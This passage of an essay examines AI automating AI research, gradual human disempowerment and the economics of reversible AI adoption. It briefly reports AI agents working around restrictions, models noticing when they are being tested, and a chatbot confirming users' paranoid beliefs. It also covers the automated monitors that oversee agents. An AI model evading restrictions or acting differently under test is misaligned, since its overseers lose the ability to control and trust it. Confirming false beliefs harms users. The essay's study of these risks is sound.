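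Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed. The results are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. OpenAI's staff still complained about the agents' research judgment. When discussing ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

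Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI, though Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

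The advances in mathematics are more striking. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that day, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

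AI has surpassed nearly everyone at some intellectual work, but this is not HLMI in the strong sense. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, while no program can check in this way whether a plan to reorganise a hospital will work.

People also remain in charge of the research. OpenAI reported in September that its staff still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and that very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. AI agents have sometimes worked around restrictions. After one such discovery in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, which is good evidence that the company could still stop.

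On August 7 OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Within a week, Astra's use of computing power fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. But researchers moved other models onto the freed machines, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so restricting one model barely slowed the work as a whole. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that in September the company's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

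### The case that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most developed reply to the argument. They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, and they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They can accept that AI will outperform people at many tasks. They mainly dispute the claims that society will hand over its important work quickly and that it will then be unable to take it back.

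Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of a method, the products people build with it, and the spread of those products, each of which moves at its own pace. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, a language model is the invention, a code editor that uses it is the product, and people who make simple apps for themselves are early adopters. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too in medicine, law and other consequential fields, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators set limits. They add that a high exam score is weak evidence of how useful a system will be at work.

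According to the 2026 safety report, AI use in the United States was far from universal, with reported use ranging from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. But the share of American workers who used general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025, and AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet had. Many of these workers probably used AI for tasks like drafting emails, which give it very little power.

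Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capability does not by itself confer power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. A system may plan battles better than any general, but it cannot move a tank until somebody connects it to one. People can limit what a system has access to, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers already do with other dangerous machines. They can also test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones, so they will find out whether it interprets instructions in absurd ways long before it runs a power station.

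This objection is strong against any argument that goes straight from intelligence to domination, but weaker against the four steps, in which people grant the access themselves because they gain from it. The idea of earning trust also assumes that good behaviour in small matters predicts good behaviour in large ones. The safety report notes that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes a good test result less informative. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They may be right, but nobody has solved it yet.

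*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) is more dismissive of the fear that AI could escape control. It reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers assumed that AI would become conscious or compete with humanity like a rival species, and few considered who owns the infrastructure or how politics might intervene. The criticism of those papers is fair, but the review covers only work listed in two academic databases by September 2024, and the four-step argument does not require AI to be conscious.

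Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor say that the comparison with earlier technologies does not show that AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI the same kind of technology as its predecessors. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* gives the example of jobs. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, but it is unclear what they would move to if machines took over that too.

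The comparison with electricity is also compatible with a change that is hard to reverse, because AI could be as normal as electricity and still be impossible to give up. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that people would lose control of it.

Slow adoption offers the least protection inside AI companies, which face few of the obstacles to using AI that a hospital does. The median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August 2026, and $2,400 by October. Slow adoption in medicine and law would not prevent control over AI research from passing to AI first. If that happened, AI systems would have designed the systems that eventually reached those fields.

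## Can people lose control gradually, without any AI seizing it?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Companies, governments and individuals would only have to keep choosing whatever is cheaper or works better. People could order obedient AI systems to hand work back, but only if somebody still had the power to give that order and a reason to give it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose both a little at a time, even if every AI system did what its users asked.

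People influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need their labor and taxes. A company must pay enough to attract workers, and a government that ruins its taxpayers soon runs short of money. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions serve people largely because of this dependence, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

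### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and workers' pay has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. The economy is mostly people making things for other people, who can buy them because they also earn wages. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers.

Employers would have several reasons to replace people with AI. They can copy a trained AI system for the cost of running it, while a new employee may need years of training. They pay social contributions and follow minimum-wage and safety laws when they hire people, but face few comparable costs when they use AI. Once students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer train for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

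Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. An invented example shows how the first could lead to the second. Suppose people receive $60 billion of the income in a $100 billion economy. The economy then grows tenfold while their share falls to 10%, so they receive $100 billion, two-thirds more than before. If AI companies have also bid up the price of land tenfold, people can afford only a sixth as much land. Housing and food could become hard to afford even if entertainment were almost free.

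Culture has been under pressure to benefit people because ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them, which limits the damage it can do. AI can write stories, recommend them, discuss them and increasingly be the audience for them, so ideas could spread without benefiting anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, now adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The example is suggestive, but people spread much of the text because they found Sydney entertaining.

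States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive to their people. A state that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues, who draw on Tilly's work, think similar pressures helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. If most tax revenue came from AI, and AI did most of the policing and paperwork, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. It could also predict and stop protests more easily. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

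### The comparison with oil states

No state has been funded by AI profits, so Kulveit and colleagues look at states funded by oil. A government with enough oil revenue does not need to tax its citizens, who then take less part in politics. It can also use the money to keep the army and powerful families loyal.

The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was a democracy long before it found large oil reserves in the North Sea in 1969, and it has remained one, so a new source of revenue does not have to undo institutions that already work. Most rich countries would adopt AI with courts, parties and elections already in place. A ruling family can seize an oil field, but income from AI may go to companies that a government has to bargain with, some of them abroad. That could spread power more widely, or it could move power from governments to companies without giving any to citizens.

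In another respect, the comparison with oil states understates the risk. Oil states still need soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse orders, but a state that had automated these jobs would not need them. Oil states are therefore reasonable evidence that a government's source of money affects how it treats people, but they cannot show what a government would do if it needed almost nobody.

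### How one loss speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to make up for other failing institutions would move the problem to the state. If AI took people's wages, for example, voters could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who once funded the government would then live on its payments, so it would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them. Similarly, a government that policed AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation would gain power over what they read.

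Influence in one area helps people gain it in another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same, and looser laws would let them earn more and spend more on lobbying. If people grew used to asking AI for news and advice, they might see less reason to object.

Kulveit and colleagues call the result effectively irreversible because reversing it would take money, votes and some agreement about what had gone wrong, and people would have been losing all three. Competition between countries makes this worse, since a country that accepted slower growth to keep people in charge could end up weaker than its rivals. They therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. They say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, though they believe people can still intervene. They also quote Andrew Critch,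 whose work on prepotent AI came up earlier. His personal estimate is that there is about a 50% chance that people will gradually give up control in a way that leads to extinction.

Competition does not always prevent reform. Many countries restricted child labour and shortened the working day even though their rivals had not. But workers won some of those reforms by striking, and a strike puts little pressure on an employer who can run the factory without the strikers.

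### Delegation and transfer

People often delegate decisions without losing control of them. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. People who had lost both could still be healthy and prosperous. By this definition, handing work to AI is ordinary delegation, rather than a transfer of control, only as long as people can still challenge its decisions, replace it and change the rules it works under.

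Suppose a city lets an AI system plan its bus routes. The council still employs a few planners, owns the passenger data and can cancel the contract. This is delegation, even if nobody checks individual routes, because people can have meaningful influence without supervising every action. Twenty years later the planners have gone, only the supplier can read the data, and the council asks the same AI system whether to renew the contract. The council still has the same legal powers but can hardly use them. This loss of control is not permanent, since the city could hire planners from elsewhere. It would become permanent only if there were no planners elsewhere or nobody could decide to hire them.

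The amount of work AI does is weak evidence that control has moved from people to AI. Two cities could leave the same number of decisions to AI while only one could take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the influence people have now from their chance of keeping or regaining it. They also point out that failing to regain it by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

### Signs of lost influence in chatbot conversations

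*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment of individuals in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They count people as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not truly their own, or act against their own values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, a chatbot might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still use GPS to go where they want.

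Since a conversation rarely reveals what a person values, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for such harm. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
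|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had in fact adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had in fact acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
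| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Claude seldom invented the distorted beliefs. More often, users already suspected, for example, that relatives or the police were watching them, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. Most users who adopted such beliefs gave no sign of regret. Users who had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude expressed regret more often, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

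Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially after May 2025. They do not know why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. As with the flattering version of GPT-4o, a company that trains its models on user approval could therefore strengthen a tendency that users would later regret.

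The study cannot show how often people were harmed. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they missed anyone who later regretted the advice and never told the chatbot. The true rates may therefore be higher. The researchers also cannot tell whether these users would have done the same after talking to a friend.

Even an accurate count would not measure gradual disempowerment. A society could keep control of its AI even if many of its people believe false things, and well-informed people could lose power because nobody needs their work. Sharma and colleagues suggest how false beliefs and loss of control might be connected. People who work with AI will probably outcompete people who work alone. If the AI's values shape the joint work more than the person's do, important work could drift away from what people want before AI replaces anyone. This is plausible, but their data do not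 test it.

### How much AI research does AI lead?

The estimate that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026 bears more directly on who decides. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI involvement from none to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

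This is still delegation, because Anthropic's staff can overrule Claude or stop using it. People can also keep the main decisions while AI does most of the work. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Yet Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. This division of decisions may be less clear outside coding. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude involved handing over a consequential task.

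Anthropic's figures on supervision are less reassuring. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. IT之家 reports that another system examines finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends roughly the 50 most urgent to people. So people review about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and rely on software to choose the right ones. That may be enough, since financial auditors also work from samples, but human control over the research already depends on tools whose judgments people mostly do not check.

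Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue for tracking the effects of automation as well as its extent, including whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps up with its speed.

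### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out politics. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up people's loss of influence but none that slows it down. People notice when a technology harms them and organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

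Expectations can also change the outcome. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction that people will lose influence to AI could instead prove false, because people who expect the loss may act early to prevent it. Jedlička calls a sudden social change of this kind a "social singularity", in which anticipation of very advanced AI transforms society before the technology arrives.

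The European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States, and China's ruling party controls companies more tightly than either. Jedlička therefore expects countries to follow several different paths instead of all losing control in the same way. These differences are probably the best argument that a loss of control wouldn't be permanent, because a country that kept control could show others how to do it and supply people who still knew how to run things. Such a country would help less if it had become too poor or weak to influence anyone.

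The Luddites lost, so the history of such revolts is only partly encouraging. Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived, that a government which suppresses one may come out stronger, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. The critique makes a smooth decline look unlikely, but a turbulent one could also leave people without control. It is also slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and argue that AI-assisted policing could defeat it.

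Another reply is that people might not want to resist. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that cultural loss is hard to notice because culture shapes what people want, so they would experience the change as a change in their own tastes. The chatbot users who felt no regret are a small, similar example. But the argument is hard to test, because it could fit both contentment and protest. Anyone who uses it should say beforehand what a freely chosen change of taste would look like.

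### Authority without work

People might keep control of an economy in which AI did nearly everything, through voting, ownership and the law. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments hesitate to cut their pensions. Shareholders choose company directors without working for the company, and courts protect the property of children who could not defend it themselves. If AI officials reliably obeyed the law, an elected government could even get its orders carried out more easily than it does now.

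These examples all come from societies that depend on human work. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire, and a government that cheated pensioners would anger people it needs. Nobody knows how secure pensions would be in a country where hardly anyone had a job.

Ownership has not always kept people in power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Because the aristocrats lost to other people, the example shows that owners of old wealth can fall behind, but it doesn't show that AI would end up in charge. Ownership would also do little for the many people who own almost nothing. If a few shareholders kept firm control of the AI, most people would lose their influence to them.

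People with legal authority need good advice to stay in control. Ministers already rely on officials who know far more than they do, and they stay in charge because they can get a second opinion. They could do the same with AI if they could consult human experts or independently built systems. If every adviser used the same model, a second opinion would be of little use.

Rules that reserve some decisions for people might help, but estimates of how much they would help are very weak. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that lose the ability to govern as they delegate more. In the simulation, safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions delayed the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. Those numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from data about real institutions.

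### Observations that would favour each side

Some of the disagreement is open to evidence:

| What to watch | Would favour Kulveit and colleagues | Would favour their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | Workers' share of income falls, and households' share of spending falls with it | Workers' share falls, but taxes or wider ownership keep households' share up |
| Government revenue | Governments that live on AI profits become less responsive to voters | Voters in those countries still change policy |
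| Limits on AI won by voters or unions | Competition leads firms to evade them or governments to repeal them | They last for years in competitive industries |
| Delegated work | Organisations try to take it back and fail | Organisations regularly take it back or change suppliers |
| AI research | AI leads more of it while people check less | People's checks keep pace, and they sometimes overrule the AI |

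Good wages in the next few years would be only weak evidence that people are not gradually losing control. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before AI can do every task. A further rise in the share of research that Claude leads would not show that people are losing control, because they can delegate a great deal of work and still be able to take it back.

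Attempts to take work back from AI would be more informative, and organisations could make them deliberately. A hospital or a ministry could run one department without AI for a month each year. If this became harder every year, the organisation would learn that it was losing the ability to work without AI before all the staff who remembered how had left.

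## How much is it worth to keep a decision reversible?

Running a department without AI for a month each year costs money because the work goes more slowly. The exercise is worth paying for if the ability to go back to working without AI is worth more than it costs. Economists call part of that ability's value quasi-option value, meaning the expected gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

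### Uncertainty, irreversibility and learning

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper that year, studied decisions to develop land that nobody could later restore. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could become farmland. The owner can clear the forest now, preserve it for ever, or wait to find out whether it contains something valuable, such as useful genetic material, and then decide. The usual method compares only the value of clearing it now with the expected value of preserving it for ever.

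Quasi-option value is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the best commitment available today. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, people cannot undo the choice, and they may learn something in time to use it. Someone who cares only about average results should count it too, because it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

Few researchers have measured the value of keeping a decision reversible. According to the OECD chapter, a study of Costa Rica's tropical forests found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents would pay over 75% less if it meant giving up the chance to learn for another year. These results differ too much to give a rule of thumb for AI.

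The prospect of learning more later can sometimes justify a larger early commitment, as Larry Epstein showed in 1980. For example, a hospital that will know by tomorrow which ward is short of nurses can keep fewer in reserve today than one that has to cover every ward without that information. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, therefore compare what later information would be worth after each possible first step. They assume that the information arrives whatever people choose. But people may learn about some of AI's harms only by using it, and economists' advice on how fast to adopt AI depends largely on whether this is true.

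### A worked example

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) studies this with a two-period model. In each period, society chooses how much AI to adopt, from none (0) to full adoption (1). Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, AI has a 20% chance of being harmful, and harmful AI does damage of 4 per period at full adoption. Society weights benefits and damage in the second period at 0.9 times those in the first. All values below are in units of one period's benefit from full adoption.

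If nobody can learn anything, full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 per period, or 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38 over both periods. Society should therefore adopt fully, even though it might regret it.

Now suppose that people can withdraw AI and that using it can reveal harm. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals the share adopted, so full adoption always reveals the harm. Full adoption is again worth 0.2 in the first period. In the second, AI has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 1, and a 20% chance of having been withdrawn and bringing nothing. The total is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92. A smaller start would be worth less, because it would give up benefits and reveal less.

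A fairly worried society should also adopt fully under these conditions. Write b for the benefit, d for the damage, p for the chance of harm and δ for the weight on the second period. Full adoption is worthwhile if

(b − pd) + δ(1 − p)b ≥ 0, which means p ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

Here the limit is 1.9/4.9, or about 39%. Gans's January 2024 manuscript has d − δb in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 61%, but the minus sign should be a plus. At a 50% chance of harm, which is below 61%, full adoption would be worth (1 − 2) + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.55, a net loss.

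The answer changes if people cannot withdraw what they have adopted. Call the first period's adoption x. It is worth 0.2x in that period, and the second period can go in two ways:

- AI is harmful and use reveals it, which has a probability of 0.2x. Society stops expanding but is stuck with x, at a net loss of 3x. This contributes −0.6x² to the expected value.
- No harm appears, so society adopts fully. It gains 1 with probability 1 − 0.2x, but there is a probability of 0.2(1 − x) that AI is harmful and nobody noticed, which costs 4. This contributes 0.2 + 0.6x.

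The total is 0.2x + 0.9(0.2 + 0.6x − 0.6x²), or 0.18 + 0.74x − 0.54x². It is highest where 0.74 = 1.08x, at about 69% adoption, and is worth 0.43 there. Full adoption is worth only 0.38. (The manuscript's formula for the best start also contains a slip, and would give 94%.)

Finally, suppose that people learn from laboratory study instead of use, and that a laboratory finds harm half the time if it exists. Adoption is again irreversible. The laboratory reports harm with probability 0.1, which leaves society stuck with x. Otherwise society adopts fully, gaining 1 with probability 0.9 and losing 4 with probability 0.1, so the expected gain is 0.5. The total is 0.2x + 0.9(0.5 − 0.3x), or 0.45 − 0.07x. Early adoption now lowers the value, so the best choice is to wait. The quasi-option value is 0.45 − 0.38 = 0.07.

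| How people learn about harm | Best start and value if reversible | Best start and value if irreversible | Value of being able to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not | 100%, worth 0.38 | 100%, worth 0.38 | 0 |
| From use | 100%, worth 0.92 | 69%, worth 0.43 | 0.49 |
| From a laboratory, half the time | 100%, worth 0.65 | 0%, worth 0.45 | 0.20 |

In the second row, society should be willing to give up almost half a period's benefits to keep the ability to withdraw AI. In the first row, that ability is worth nothing because nobody would ever find a reason to use it. Money spent on fallback staff and spare systems is therefore partly wasted if no one is looking for harm.

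Partial reversal can also be useful. Gans considers only complete reversal and no reversal, but if people could withdraw half of what they had adopted, starting with full adoption would again be best when use reveals harm, and would be worth 0.65.

### What a pause would have to achieve

The example can also be used to test proposals to pause AI. If adoption is irreversible and society waits one period without learning anything, it gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, less than half of what it would get by adopting at once. For waiting to beat immediate adoption, the laboratory has to detect a harm at least 37% of the time when one exists. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, therefore bases the case for a pause on what people would learn during it.

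Gans doubts that they would learn enough. Laboratories can test a drug or a building material because it behaves much the same outside the laboratory. But the effects of AI on schools, jobs or social media depend on how millions of people respond to it. In education, a chatbot may first make it harder to assess students and later give them better individual teaching, so even a careful short trial could mislead.

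If people learn mainly from use, the prospect of learning can also lead a society that expects more damage than benefit to adopt AI sooner. If the chance of harm in the example rises to 26%, expected damage is 1.04 per period, slightly more than the benefit, and a society that could learn nothing would never adopt. If use reveals harm, society does best to start at about 47% adoption, even when it can't reverse that adoption, because the chance to find out that AI is safe is worth a small expected loss in the first period.

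Moonshot measured its model's hacking ability before release, but the possible loss of skill among Polish endoscopists could be detected only because clinics had used the AI tool. So testing before release seems most useful for finding dangerous abilities, while a limited rollout seems most useful for finding effects on people and institutions. In a 2024 commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

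### Many sectors and a fear that fades

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the best-known economic argument for slow adoption. In its model, each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". If that happens, the sectors that have switched suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and only some of them can switch back.

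Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without one therefore lowers the chance that one is coming, which by Bayes' rule falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. People learn this by waiting, as in Gans's laboratory case, because the speed of adoption does not affect when a disaster arrives.

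In the numerical example, half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, people discount the future at 4%, and the two technologies start out equally productive. If N is a sector's output with the new technology, O its output with the old one and D the damage as a multiple of N, the sector should switch when

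N − O > pλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, p is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming (5%), and η is the chance of being stuck (50%). The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector over all future years, where ρ is the discount rate and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies. The least harmful sectors switch first.

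Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Applying their rule every ten years gives these shares of sectors, provided no disaster has happened:

| Years from the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
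| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology should enter use sooner, in about year 9 instead of year 18, but should take much longer to spread. A single sector in year 30 shows why, assuming damages of twice output and an old output of 1. With slower growth, switching gains 0.20 a year and carries an expected loss of 0.18, so the sector should switch. With faster growth, the gain rises to 0.72 but the expected loss rises to 1.20, so the sector should wait.

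The loss grows so much because a technology that improves by 3.8% a year also becomes 3.8% more damaging each year. That growth nearly offsets a discount rate of 4%, so damage far in the future counts almost as much as damage now. By the same logic, the benefits of a safe technology last so long that a few years' delay hardly reduces them.

This result depends heavily on the discount rate. The forecast behind the growth figures ranges up to 3.6 percentage points of extra growth, for a total of 5.6%. Future benefits would then grow faster than people discount them, so their total value would be infinite and the model would have no solution. The conclusion also reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, where faster growth should speed up adoption. The model reasonably supports the claim that irreversible harm can justify a slow start, but its figures of 40 and 60 years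 deserve much less trust.

*Too fast to adjust* (2026) gives another reason to go slowly, one that doesn't depend on the risk of disaster or the chance to learn. In its model, the economy can absorb only so much displacement at a time, so a gradual rollout can beat an instant one. However, faster growth weakens the case for going slowly in this model, and once the technology's growth advantage passes a threshold, no slower rollout beats instant adoption.

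### How this compares with the actual spread of AI

AI has spread much faster than this. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, and *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using AI tools by late 2024. If the model's timeline had begun when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the first sector would switch in about 2032 with the faster technology and 2041 with the slower one.

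The comparison exaggerates the gap because the model counts only sectors that have moved all their production to the new technology. Software is closer to that point, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code.

The order in which sectors adopt AI may matter more than the average speed. In the model, the sectors that could do the most harm should adopt it last. AI companies have been among the first to hand over their own work to AI, including research on more capable AI. If relying on AI for this work is among the riskier uses, the actual order is nearly the reverse of the best one.

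### Taxes, restricted sectors and speed limits

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it could do. In one version, a company counts only the square root of the damage to society, so if society would lose five times output, the company counts a loss of about 2.2 times output. All sectors would then switch by about year 30 with the slower technology, which is 12 years too soon, and by about year 40 with the faster one, which is 19 years too soon.

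A tax on using the technology could correct this if it equalled the expected damage that each company ignores. With the slower technology, the tax in the most dangerous sector would start at about 99% of output, which is close to a ban, and fall to 16% after 40 years without a disaster. The government would need a separate estimate for every sector. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first, so a social media company that profits from disinformation might still switch before a harmless manufacturer.

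Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with low potential damage may adopt the technology freely and the others have to wait until a set date. This can work better than no regulation, and combining it with a tax works better than either on its own. The regulator needs to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, but not the exact damage in each.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use "sandbox" in the more familiar sense of a limited trial. They find that taxes fall short because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot see what each one believes. In their scheme, the regulator either allows immediate release or requires a trial, after which it decides whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. Unlike barring AI from a sector, a trial produces evidence.

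A regulator may also know less than the company it regulates. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that a company can expand but never shrink, and that people learn about both by using it and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and it adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

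The company is free to stay below the cap. It knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to expand, so if it holds back, it probably has a reason. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately learns. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace, which matters because a company may push ahead if it expects the regulator to give in. But the proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, which it could not do with copies of an open-weight model.

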